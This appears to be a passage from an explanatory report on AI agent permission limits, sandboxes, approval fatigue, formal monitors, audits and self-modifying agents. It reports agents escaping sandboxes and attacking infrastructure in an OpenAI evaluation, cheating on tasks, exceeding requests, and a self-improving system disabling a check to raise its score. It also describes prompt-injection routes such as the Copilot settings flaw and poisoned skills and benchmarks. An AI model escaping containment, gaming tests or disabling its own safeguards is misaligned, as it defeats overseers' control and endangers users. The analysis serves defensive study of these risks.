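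OpenAI ran the evaluation with reduced safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The agents ran without the system prompts used in OpenAI's products, the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work in those products, and auto-review, in which a second model checks tool calls that need extra permission. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI had trained for persistence and did not plan to release. OpenAI also used GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which it sells.

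In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. If these figures hold up, a customer's coding agent is much less likely to attempt a similar attack.

The missing safeguards would have made the agents less likely to attack the package server, or more likely to be stopped when they tried, but would not have reduced what the server could reach. A company that gives its coding agent a similar server therefore has the same gap, and relies on prompts, training and classifiers to keep the agent from exploiting it. Those protections may be adequate for an agent fixing a website, since few such tasks are impossible and the agent has little reason to probe its surroundings.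 They are less secure when an outside attacker is trying to steer the agent.

### Incidents with other causes

An agent can stay inside its sandbox and still cause harm outside it. Karliner, who heads a security vendor and wrote the SC Media commentary, says his researchers presented seven case studies of sandbox escapes involving popular coding tools, all caused by interactions between a restricted agent and trusted software outside its sandbox. The altered formatting tool in the table is an example of this kind of failure. Karliner argues that the security boundary has to include every system that receives, trusts or acts on what the agent produces, which for a coding agent could mean the editor, the test server and the release system.

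A well-designed limit gives no protection if the environment the agent runs in doesn't match the design. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. The Decoder reports METR's account that Anthropic's agents, too, had escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks.

Sometimes the agent does something unwanted with permissions it already has. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several such cases from the company's internal incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a shared repository. Another copied an engineer's access token onto an internal computing cluster. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, also described agents that did more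 than anyone had asked while staying within their permissions.

Narrower permissions would prevent some of this. An agent that tidies one developer's branches doesn't need permission to delete everyone else's. But the developer may not know in advance what the task will require, so many products ask for approval while the agent works.

### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93 per cent of its permission requests, according to the post on auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. Users could approve this many requests and still be reading them, because most are probably harmless. They rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented, so they do read some of what it shows them.

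Anthropic tested users' attention to permission requests in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

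The decline fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as the number grows. But testers let through more than 80 per cent of these commands even at the start of a session, so preventing fatigue would not stop most of them. Some testers may not have recognised the danger, or may have cared little about a project that wasn't theirs. Anthropic used the study to justify replacing manual approval with its own classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome.

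That classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6 per cent. For commands this obviously dangerous, a typical reviewer adds very little to the classifier. Careful reviewers may add more in ambiguous cases. The classifier's lower catch rate for overeager actions, 83 per cent, is based on only 52 real cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

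Many users turn off permission requests. Anthropic says 62 per cent of users have at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had approved actions automatically. In 31, the request gave the user too little information, for example because it named a script without showing what it would do.

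### What changes when there are fewer requests

A sandbox can reduce the number of permission requests by letting the agent act freely inside a boundary. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports 84 per cent fewer requests in internal use, but this figure doesn't measure how carefully users read the remaining ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that this approach works only if the sandbox is correctly configured, so it replaces one assumption in the table with another.

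Asking people for approval less often does not necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which exceeded what the user had asked for. Some participants decided whether to approve each action. Others first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

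The standing rules reduced the average number of approval requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but participants who used them blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's overreach. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 8.1 to 32.1 points, so the size of the difference is quite uncertain. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. Under the rules, 148 excessive actions went ahead, and users had approved 133 of them when asked. Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't show that fewer requests caused the weaker protection. The result is still evidence against the idea that people will reject bad actions once they have fewer requests to review.

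It also matters which approval requests are kept when their number is reduced. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) used simulated approvers and found that an attacker who flooded them with requests always succeeded when requests were not limited. With limits, the attacker succeeded in 45 to 60 per cent of trials for most of the designs tested. In a separate simulation that assumed people tire during a session, reducing the number of requests helped only if the remaining ones covered the actions that mattered. For the coding agent, that would mean asking for approval of a new network address or a change to the release system, and leaving ordinary test runs to the sandbox.

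### Repairable faults or a losing race

The Hugging Face incident can be read as a series of ordinary engineering faults. OpenAI gave many agents the same credential, connected their package server to the internet, and left a publicly known flaw unpatched on a machine that agents took over on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the warnings OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, an internal team saw that agents were using the package server as a message board and accessing the internet, which was forbidden. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an evaluation whose agents were using the server both as a message board and as a route into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Better security practice could have prevented much of what followed.

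Capable agents may find new faults faster than defenders can repair the old ones. OpenAI took the compromised server offline on 5 July, blocked the known flaws and restricted what agents could request from it. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again through a previously unknown flaw. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect better security controls alone will not be enough as agents improve.

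A rough calculation shows what such a race would mean. Suppose agents take *f* days to find a new route after each repair, and defenders take *r* days to notice and close it. Then:

share of time a route is open = *r* / (*f* + *r*)

In July, *f* was about one day and *r* was about twelve days, counted from 8 July until OpenAI began containing the agents on 20 July. At those rates, a route would be open 92 per cent of the time. If OpenAI had responded in a day, the share would still have been 50 per cent. These numbers come from a single round. A fresh set of agents might have needed longer, because OpenAI had trained some of these agents while the earlier message board and internet access existed, which gave them an advantage.

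The calculation also assumes that defenders close one flaw at a time. Disconnecting the package server from the internet would close every route that depends on its connection, including routes through undiscovered flaws. The July evidence therefore supports pessimism about patching more strongly than pessimism about containment in general. But agents need some permitted services to be useful, and defenders face the same question about how far each new one can reach.

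Testing successive models in the same environment would help distinguish between the two interpretations. If stronger models escaped sooner while repairs took as long as before, defenders would be falling behind. The kind of flaw also matters. Repeated escapes through shared credentials and over-connected servers would point to poor engineering, while escapes through new flaws in small, carefully isolated systems would suggest a deeper problem.

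Another test is whether a repair stops attacks that its designers haven't seen. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic examples, and Anthropic then strengthened it. Apollo tested the new version on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one would have missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those that the old one would have caught. This is encouraging evidence that repairs can generalise, but it covers one round of repairs to a classifier, and a sandbox might behave differently.

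Public incident reports can't show whether limits are failing more often as agents improve, because they rarely count the attempts that a limit stopped. METR documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious. Researchers could measure the trend if those logs also recorded blocked attempts, the model involved and the time each repair took.

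## How can anyone check that a limit works?

A log with no breaches could come from a limit that works, one that no agent has tried to cross, or one that nobody switched on. To tell these apart, an auditor has to answer four questions, each with its own kind of evidence. The examples in the table use the coding agent's network block, which is meant to allow connections only to the package server.

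| Question | How the block could fail | Evidence | What the evidence can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the policy say what the company intended? | The permitted addresses include a public file-sharing site | Policy review, automated analysis of the rules | Whether the company thought of every harm |
| Does the mechanism enforce the policy? | The firewall overlooks one kind of connection | Formal proof, adversarial testing | Whether the proof's assumptions hold, or what an untried attack would do |
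| Is that mechanism the one running? | The job started without its sandbox | Attestation, signed builds | Whether the approved software is any good |
| Has it changed since the last check? | An administrator added an address in March | Tamper-evident logs, change control | Changes that nobody recorded |

### Reading the policy

A reviewer compares the rules with what the company wanted, which can take some investigation. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes a setting, off by default, that adds "recommended" domains to the addresses an agent may contact. The list has more than a hundred entries, including code-hosting sites and cloud storage where anyone can open an account. GitLab warns that these domains could be used to take data out, a risk a reviewer might miss by assuming that the list contains only package servers.

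Software can help check longer policies. According to Sistla and colleagues, the policy language Cedar and NVIDIA's sandbox OpenShell both come with formal checks, such as whether one policy permits anything another forbids. These checks cover one action at a time, so they can't show whether a series of permitted actions would leak a file.

Tether, the monitor that labels files and blocks uploads of secret ones, includes a way to check whole sequences of actions. The policy's author describes a bad state, such as "secret data has reached the agent's context". A language model then tries to prove that no sequence of permitted actions leads to that state, or to find one that does. Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, checks the result. If the language model makes a mistake, it can waste time, but Lean should reject a false proof.

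### What Tether proves and what it assumes

If *S*₀ is the starting state and Π the policy, the claim to prove is:

for every sequence *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ of actions that Π allows, the state reached from *S*₀ is not bad

The proof works by induction. It shows that the starting state is safe and that no single permitted action leads from a safe state to an unsafe one, so the length of the sequence doesn't matter. Sistla and colleagues proved seven guarantees for the policy they used in their benchmark tests:

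- Secret data never enters the agent's context, provided none was there at the start.
- Secret data stays on the local network, and sensitive data reaches only local machines and the application's own services.
- The agent sends nothing to a host on the blocklist.
- If a task has a list of permitted hosts, the agent contacts only those, local machines and the application's services.
- Protected system files stay unchanged, apart from listed exceptions.
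- An agent that has read sensitive, secret or untrusted data can't raise its privileges.
- Such an agent also can't change protected files, apart from caches, even where an exception would otherwise let it.

They also proved some facts about the policy language itself. For instance, adding a permissive rule can't override an existing denial, and the order of the rules makes no difference.

These guarantees depend on how files are labelled. Tether treats files as public by default, so an agent could upload an unlabelled confidential file without contradicting any of the theorems. The default labels also rank the file where Linux keeps its hashed passwords as "internal", one step above public. The policy permits uploads of internal data to any host that isn't blocked, unless the task's settings are stricter. Uploading the password file wouldn't violate the guarantee about leaks, which covers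 only secret and sensitive data. A reviewer would need to ask whether there is a good reason for that label.

A larger gap is that the theorems concern 11 abstract actions, such as "copy" and "upload", which a component called Isolate must infer from a command's system calls. Nobody has proved that these inferences are right. If Isolate misses a copy, the new file gets too low a label, and the monitor permits an upload it should block, even though it applies its rules correctly. The guarantee also depends on the operating system's kernel, the tracing software, the network proxy and Lean working correctly.

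The researchers tested Isolate by fuzzing, or running it on many randomly generated inputs. For each test, they generated a random pattern of file copies and merges. They gave the monitor this pattern as abstract actions, and also ran it as a real script that carried out each step by a randomly chosen method. The monitor should make the same decision and assign the same labels in both cases. The researchers also instructed a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to get past Tether. Its success rate fell from 40 per cent to zero over three versions of Tether, as they fixed gaps such as a failure to track files that had a second name.

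Michael and Roesner's July 2026 survey found that none of the 21 permission systems it reviewed had a proof that its enforcement was correct. FORGE and one other system had formal analyses of their designs, but the code implementing them was unverified. Tether, which came later, narrows this gap because its monitor runs the same definitions used in its proofs. But enforcement also depends on Isolate, so the survey's finding would still apply to Tether as a whole. Sistla and colleagues suggest that busier deployments could rewrite the monitor in a faster language and test the two versions against each other, which would add another unproved assumption between the theorems and the running code.

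### What 300 failed attacks establish

Suppose a tester makes *n* independent attempts to breach a limit, each with the same probability *p* of success. The probability that they all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest breach rate consistent with no breaches is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For *n* = 300, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 per cent

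If 300 attempts to breach a limit all fail, the true breach rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. At that rate, an agent that made another 300 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Lowering that upper bound to 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000 attempts without a breach.

Tether blocked all 344 attacks in its benchmark tests, which gives a bound of about 0.9 per cent by this formula. That bound is too low, because the attacks weren't independent. One benchmark supplied 199 of them, and these had only four malicious goals. If Tether blocks one attempt at a goal, it will probably block a similar attempt too, so the second adds little information.

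The formula fits even less well when an agent searches for gaps, because the agent can learn from each refusal and try something different, which changes its chance of success. Once it finds a gap, it can use it every time. In the Hugging Face incident, agents also shared what they had found, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others. Random trials estimate how often an agent would find a gap by chance, and that rate may be very low even when a determined search would find one in an afternoon.

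The test with Gemini was closer to a search. Sistla and colleagues gave it 10 tasks with up to 15 rounds each, and a round ended after 30 executed commands or 20 refusals. A second model discarded any command outside Tether's stated coverage, so Gemini couldn't look for gaps there. In the final result, Gemini found nothing within this budget, though a stronger model might need fewer attempts.

A successful attack can be more useful to the designers than a long run of failed ones. Sistla and colleagues point out that each bypass of a monitor like theirs has a specific cause that an engineer can find and fix, whereas a reworded prompt may still fail on similar inputs.

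### A job that ran without its sandbox

Even a well-tested sandbox has no effect on a job that runs outside it. According to GitLab, its agent jobs get a sandbox only if the software image contains Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, the job runs on a GitLab runner (a machine that carries out jobs), and the job can create the isolated views of users and files that the sandbox needs.

By default, a job that misses one of these conditions runs without the sandbox, with only a warning in its log. The network policy also stops applying, so the agent can reach anything the runner can. The job may still finish successfully, so the developer has little reason to open the log.

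The newer fail-closed setting stops the job if the sandbox software is missing or can't create a sandbox. Administrators or the owners of a top-level group can turn it on, and individual projects can't turn it off. It protects less when a project chooses its own software image or uses a set-up script, because the project then controls which program runs under the sandbox's name. GitLab says set-up scripts run before the sandbox starts and can read the access token of whoever started the job. Anyone who can edit the script can therefore affect other people's jobs, and GitLab advises projects to require a security reviewer to approve changes to it.

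GitLab also recommends testing the sandbox with a job that prints its own evidence. The right results depend on whether administrators have chosen flexible mode, in which a project can add permitted addresses, or strict mode, in which GitLab ignores the project's additions. Under the documented rules, a test job should get these results:

| What the test job attempts | Flexible mode | Strict mode | No sandbox or other firewall |
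|---|---|---|---|
| Contact the GitLab server | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Contact an address that only the project permits | Succeeds | Blocked | Succeeds |
| Contact an address that nobody permits | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeds |
| Read the folder where SSH login keys are stored | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeds |

An attempt to reach an address that nobody permits shows whether there is a sandbox at all, and an attempt to reach the project's own address shows which of the two modes is in use. Contacting the GitLab server is a control. If that fails too, the network may be down, and the other failed connections are not evidence of a sandbox.

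This test covers one project, with one software image, on one runner. It also relies on the job's own output, which a project that controls the image can control. GitLab recommends a firewall on the runner's host to limit jobs that lose their sandbox. The firewall's records would be better evidence because the job could not alter them.

According to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, an agent receives no tools if the service that looks up the rules keeps failing, but it may always use a tool that nobody has written a rule for. An auditor who confirmed only that the system fails closed would miss this default, because it is part of the policy and applies when the lookup is working.

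Faults that stop work are easier to notice than missing protection. In June 2026, a change to the default configuration prevented agent jobs from starting when the sandbox was active, because the sandbox's proxy couldn't handle a type of connection the jobs needed. GitLab classed this as a severity 2 incident, and engineers rolled out a fix (*Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start*, 2026). A missing sandbox doesn't stop jobs, so somebody has to check for it. Searching old job logs for the warning would be an easy way to start.

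### Evidence about what is running

A program's name is weak evidence that it is the right program. With a signed build, the developer signs a hash of the program, and the machine recomputes the hash and checks the signature before running it. With attestation, the processor signs a statement about what it loaded, as in the earlier example of a payment service checking a refund monitor. In GitLab's case, a signature check would help only if it ran somewhere the project couldn't alter, because otherwise the project could replace the checker along with the sandbox.

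A faulty sandbox can have a valid signature. The hash may also leave out the settings. If the permitted addresses are in a separate file, a sandbox that allows every address has the same hash as one that allows a single address, so an auditor would also need a hash of that file. Attestation describes the software as it was when it loaded, and physical attacks on attestation keys make it less convincing when the server's owner is the one being audited.

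### Evidence about what has changed

An audit can be out of date the next day if developers change the system. GitLab's *Allow /tmp writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* records a change that began as a convenience. Agents kept trying to use a standard folder for temporary files, but the sandbox let them write only in one part of it. GitLab opened the whole folder and moved the sandbox's settings to a directory that agents can't overwrite. If a reviewer had approved the wider access without the move, agents might have been able to edit the settings that confined them.

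Change control means that somebody other than the author has to approve a change before it takes effect. GitLab keeps each project's network policy in a file in the repository, and *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows* explains that the usual approval rules protect it. The file's history shows an auditor who made each edit and when. That history doesn't cover group-wide settings, which administrators change through GitLab's web interface, so an auditor has to look in both places.

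Whoever can change a limit may also be able to edit the record of the change. A tamper-evident log makes this detectable by including the hash of the previous entry in each new one. If *e*ᵢ is the *i*th entry and *H* is the hash function, then:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Suppose an auditor copies *h*₁₀₀ on Friday, and an administrator deletes entry 40 over the weekend. Every later hash depends on entry 40, so the value recomputed on Monday won't match the auditor's copy. If nobody had kept a copy elsewhere, the administrator could rebuild the chain undetected. The log will also be missing any event that the software never recorded, such as a connection made by a job running without its sandbox.

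### Who has to check

A company can do all of this for its own benefit, but few laws require it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois as the first US state to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models, the most advanced ones. The governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit duty begins a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and has no counterpart in the California or New York laws. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The maximum for a first violation is less than 0.2 per cent of such a developer's annual revenue.

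The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is earlier than the one the governor signed, sets rules for auditing developers. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report.

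The law covers permission limits only indirectly, because the auditor checks whether the developer has written, published and followed a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The framework has to address a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" when the developer uses it internally. If the developer promises in the framework to run internal agents in a sandbox, the auditor has a reason to examine the sandbox. A developer that made a vaguer promise might pass the audit without a sandbox. The software company in the running example would have no audit duty, since it uses a coding agent but doesn't train frontier models.

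California's AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors, but wouldn't itself require companies to have their sandboxes tested. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that six technology companies had signed a White House accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Agents' permissions could count as internal controls, but the accord is voluntary.

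Federal standards may eventually address more directly whether a limit works. GitLab (2026), which sells software to government agencies, says the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme on security standards for AI agents in February 2026. According to GitLab, the programme gives agencies a reference for how AI agents should prove their identity, receive permissions and leave logs. A standard would be useful in an audit only if it were specific enough for a system to fail it. For example, it might require a job to stop when its sandbox is missing, which GitLab currently leaves to its customers to decide.

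## What happens when the agent can rewrite its own code?

Change control and logs can keep an audit up to date when only people can change the system. A self-modifying agent can also change the system, by making lasting changes to its own memory, tools, harness code or model weights. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that a safety certificate for such an agent covers only the version the auditor examined, and the agent may have changed before anyone relies on the certificate.

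*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) counts an agent as self-evolving if it makes lasting changes to its own parts, in response to experience, to improve its future performance. The survey describes self-evolution without any human involvement as an aspiration, not current practice. An agent that can change only some of its parts endangers only the limits that depend on those parts.

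### What an agent can change

The table runs from the shallowest changes to the deepest. The examples again use the coding agent that may not deploy software.

| What the agent can change | Example | Limits that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and prompts | It saves a note that the developer has approved deployments | Instruction-only rules |
| Tools | It saves an upload script as a reusable tool | Lists of permitted tools, and reviews of tools before use |
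| Harness code | It rewrites the function that runs tool calls | Monitors, approval requests and logs inside the harness |
| Permission settings | It adds an address to the list it may contact | Every monitor or sandbox that reads those settings |
| Model weights | It trains its next version on its own past work | Trained dispositions, and classifiers built on the same model |
| The procedure that makes the changes | It edits the tests that each new version must pass | Every safeguard that those tests protect |

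Even the shallowest layer, memory, makes prompt injection worse. If an agent keeps nothing between sessions, an injected instruction disappears when the session ends, but an instruction saved to memory can influence later sessions without further effort from the attacker. A saved tool is more dangerous than a saved note because the tool runs as code, while the note can only influence the model's choices. People can delete either once they find it, but Lin and colleagues note that changes to weights can't be reversed so precisely.

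A small change to an agent can be more dangerous than a deeper one, such as retraining its model. One new line in the permission settings could remove an operating-system block on network connections, which retraining would leave intact.

The last row of the table differs from the others because it concerns how all the other changes happen. Lin and colleagues write an update as:

θₜ₊₁ = *f*(θₜ, τₜ, *r*ₜ)

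Here θₜ is the agent's whole state at step *t*, τₜ is the record of what it did, *r*ₜ is the feedback it received, and *f* is the procedure that turns these into the next version. When a vendor updates ordinary software, a team of engineers carries out *f*. In some self-modifying agents, part of *f* belongs to θ, so the agent can edit it. If the company writes into *f* that every new version must keep the ban on deployment, that requirement lasts only until a version changes *f*.

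### A permitted write to the settings file

In the simplest failure, the agent removes a limit with one edit. Suppose the ban on deployment is a line in a settings file, and the file is in a repository the agent is allowed to edit. The policy permits the agent to remove that line, so the monitor correctly allows the edit. When the agent then deploys, the monitor correctly allows the deployment because the new policy no longer bans it.

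GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had a flaw that let it turn off its own confirmation prompts (CVE-2025-53773 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities). Its agent mode asked the user to confirm terminal commands, but it could write files in the workspace without asking, and one of those files held a setting that turned off every confirmation. An instruction hidden in a source file could make the agent change that setting and then run a command without the user's approval. The published report demonstrated this with a command that only opened a calculator. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) analyses the flaw formally.

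Dongol compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The real agent has relative integrity if an attacker can't make it do anything that the reference agent couldn't also do, given the same trusted inputs and some untrusted text. For example, an agent that pays an invoice may be tricked into paying a fraudster named as the payee, but it still passes this test because the reference agent would make the same payment. If it obeys an instruction to add a second payment, it fails, because no invoice makes the reference agent pay twice. Copilot failed because the reference agent never runs the injected command.

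Dongol also proves that a monitor can guarantee relative integrity. Let *D* be the set of requests that the monitor must block, and let "deny mode" be the state in which it blocks them. The theorem places three conditions on the monitor, besides some on the agent:

1. In deny mode, the monitor denies every request in *D*, and a denial doesn't change the monitor's state.
2. Reading untrusted text puts the monitor in deny mode.
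3. Only the start of a fresh session ends deny mode.

Call the agent tainted once it has read untrusted text in the current session. The proof depends on an implication that has to hold at every step:

the agent is tainted ⇒ the monitor is in deny mode

In the Copilot attack, the implication fails at the third step.

| Step | Agent tainted? | Monitor blocks unapproved commands? |
|---|---|---|
| The task starts | No | Yes |
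| The agent reads the source file | Yes | Yes |
| The agent changes the setting | Yes | No |
| The agent runs the command | Yes | No |

Dongol explains that the theorem doesn't apply because a permitted write switches off the denial, but he doesn't say which condition fails. If *D* contains only the command, the write breaks the third condition because it ends deny mode mid-session. If *D* also contains the write, the first condition fails instead, because the monitor allows a request it should deny. The theorem, which Dongol checked with proof software, is unaffected. It assumes that no action the agent is permitted to take can turn the monitor off, but in Copilot a permitted write could do so.

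He describes two repairs that restore the guarantee. In the first, as soon as the agent reads untrusted text, the monitor can withdraw the agent's ability to write the settings and turn off automatic approval in case an earlier step turned it on. Withdrawing only the approval for commands would not help, because the agent could restore it. The second repair keeps the configuration where the agent cannot change it, as Codex does with its read-only folder.

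According to Dongol, later changes to VS Code, the editor Copilot works in, correspond to the second repair. Since version 1.104, the user has to turn on automatic approval of terminal commands in the chat view, and the agent asks before it edits the workspace's settings. The proof for this repair assumes that the user withholds approval, which is optimistic given how few testers in Anthropic's study refused a dangerous command.

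### How selection removes safeguards

A safeguard can also disappear when no attacker is involved and the agent isn't trying to remove it. Many self-modifying systems produce several new versions of an agent, score them on test tasks and build the next generation from those that score well. Safeguards tend to lower the score, because a security scan takes time and a blocked action may leave a task unfinished. If the score counts only finished tasks, a version that has lost the scan by accident scores slightly higher than the others, so the system keeps it. Lin and colleagues cite research in which safety training reduced a model's reasoning performance, which suggests that safeguards can lower performance in practice.

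The Darwin Gödel Machine is a research system that rewrites its own code and builds on versions that do well in coding tests. Its developers reported that one version raised its score by disabling a check instead of fixing the fault the check was meant to detect.

Even without selection, small risks accumulate over many edits. Suppose each edit has a 99 per cent chance of leaving a safeguard intact, and the edits are independent. The chance that the safeguard survives 200 edits is:

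0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, or about 13 per cent

The safeguard's chance of surviving falls to one half after about 69 edits. For it to have a 90 per cent chance of surviving all 200 edits, each edit would need about a 99.95 per cent chance of preserving it.

Independence is a poor assumption when the system selects among versions, because an edit that removes a safeguard that lowers scores is more likely to be kept than one that doesn't. Suppose the system makes ten candidates in each generation, and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the safeguard. If the system picks one at random, the safeguard has a 99 per cent chance of surviving that generation. But if the system picks the highest scorer, and candidates without the safeguard always outscore those with it, the safeguard survives only if all ten candidates keep it, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4 per cent.

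| How the system picks the next version | Safeguard survives one generation | Safeguard survives 20 generations |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 99% | 82% |
| By score, and losing the safeguard raises the score | 90.4% | 13% |
| By score, and losing the safeguard lowers the score | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

When selection works against the safeguard, it is as likely to be lost in 20 generations as in 200 independent edits. It is also unlikely to return, because a candidate that restored it would score lower. Some real systems occasionally build on a lower-scoring version, which would slow the loss. The last row shows that selection can protect a safeguard just as strongly, for example if any version without it fails the tests. This works only for safeguards that someone remembered to test, and only while the agent can't edit the tests.

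A safeguard may also weaken gradually. In a hypothetical example from Lin and colleagues, compliance with safety rules falls by 1 per cent in each generation, which adds up to a fall of about 40 per cent after 50 generations. An auditor who compared each version only with the previous one might never notice the decline, but a comparison with the original would make it obvious.

### OpenClaw and Hermes

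Lin and colleagues also tested two popular open-source assistants that people run on their own machines. In *Hermes Agent*, Nous Research describes Hermes as a self-improving agent with lasting memory and skills it creates for itself. A skill is a saved procedure, often including code, that the agent can reuse. OpenClaw can also draft skills, but the project describes a new skill as a pending proposal rather than a direct change to the skills in use.

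The researchers wrote 40 test payloads, ten for each of four goals: corrupting the agent's behaviour, leaking system secrets, exhausting resources and exposing users' personal data. They ran each payload three times on the June 2026 versions of both assistants, with GPT-5 as the model. Hermes can gain a skill in two ways. A user can install one from a shared hub, and a scanner based on a language model checks it first. Hermes also runs a background review that turns recent conversations into skills, which the scanner doesn't check by default.

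| Route | Result for the 40 payloads |
|---|---|
| Hermes, background review without the scanner | All 40 persisted as skill files |
| Hermes, installation from the hub with the scanner | The scanner stopped 1, and flagged 3 others in some runs without stopping them |
| OpenClaw | All 40 waited in a queue for the user's approval |

The two figures, 40 payloads that persisted and one that the scanner stopped, therefore come from different routes. The paper's abstract combines them, giving the scanner's 2.5 per cent success rate as a result for the background review, where the scanner never ran. Its conclusion also says the scanner blocked five of eight payloads, which contradicts the results.

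Hermes doesn't scan the skills it writes itself because it treats them as trustworthy, unlike skills from outside. But its background review writes these skills from conversations that may include text from strangers. In one test, a document contained an instruction to send a credential to an outside address. The review turned this instruction into a skill whose innocent-looking function for validating credentials sent them to that address. This rewriting may explain why the scanner did so badly even where it ran.

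The study counted a payload as successful once Hermes had saved it, which is a weaker result than showing that it caused harm. Some payloads resemble ordinary requests. One asks for a skill that logs the conversation and the system's set-up, and another for a skill that improves all the other skills. To reject such skills, a scanner would have to judge whether the user would have wanted everything they do. OpenClaw's perfect score is also less impressive than it looks, because a queue that holds every proposal would hold 40 useful ones too.

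Lin and colleagues' experiment doesn't support their claim that a self-evolving agent has "no immutable anchor", meaning that it can change every component, including those that defend it, for either assistant, Hermes or OpenClaw. The payloads reached Hermes by a route its scanner didn't cover, an ordinary gap that also affects agents unable to modify themselves. Hermes didn't rewrite the scanner. It saved one payload meant to remove a guardrail, but that doesn't establish that the guardrail stopped working. Neither assistant could alter GPT-5's weights. OpenClaw's queue was also a fixed point, provided the agent couldn't approve its own proposals.

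The claim is more plausible for a system in which the agent can modify everything, including its own update procedure. Lin and colleagues themselves recommend placing critical constraints outside the part that the agent can modify, which assumes that such a place exists.

It is less certain how long OpenClaw's queue would remain effective. The study counted a queued payload as blocked, although a user might have approved it. The queue also depends on a setting. A sample configuration in OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* makes proposals wait for approval and stops the agent from drafting them on its own initiative, but an "auto" setting skips the approval request in environments the user trusts.

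According to an apparently unofficial guide, also called *Skill Workshop*, version 2026.10.4 uses "auto" by default for both learning and approval, and the next release will change the arrangement again. If the guide is right, anyone who installed that version and kept its default settings would not have had the protection that stopped all 40 payloads in June. The protection would be missing because the software's maintainers changed a default, not because of an attack or because the agent modified itself.

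OpenClaw lets users undo a review's changes to skills by restoring the saved versions. This would remove a malicious skill once somebody noticed it, but it couldn't recall data the skill had already sent out.

### Poisoned benchmarks

In the Hermes tests, the malicious content reached the agent through its everyday work. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) instead put malicious content in the tests that an agent uses to improve itself. Their title refers to a 1984 lecture in which the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserts a hidden flaw into programs, including new copies of the compiler. Recompiling the compiler from clean source code doesn't remove the flaw.

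The study examined three research systems: the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents. All three leave the model's weights unchanged and modify the prompts, tools or code around it. The attacker could supply the benchmark but couldn't tamper with the agent, its harness or its model.

The main benchmark asked the agent to write programs that fetch a page over a secure connection. Such programs normally check the website's certificate, which helps to prove that the site is genuine. The test servers' certificates had not been issued by any recognised authority, so a program passed only if it skipped this safeguard. Skipping it can be reasonable for a company's internal server, so the tasks could look legitimate.

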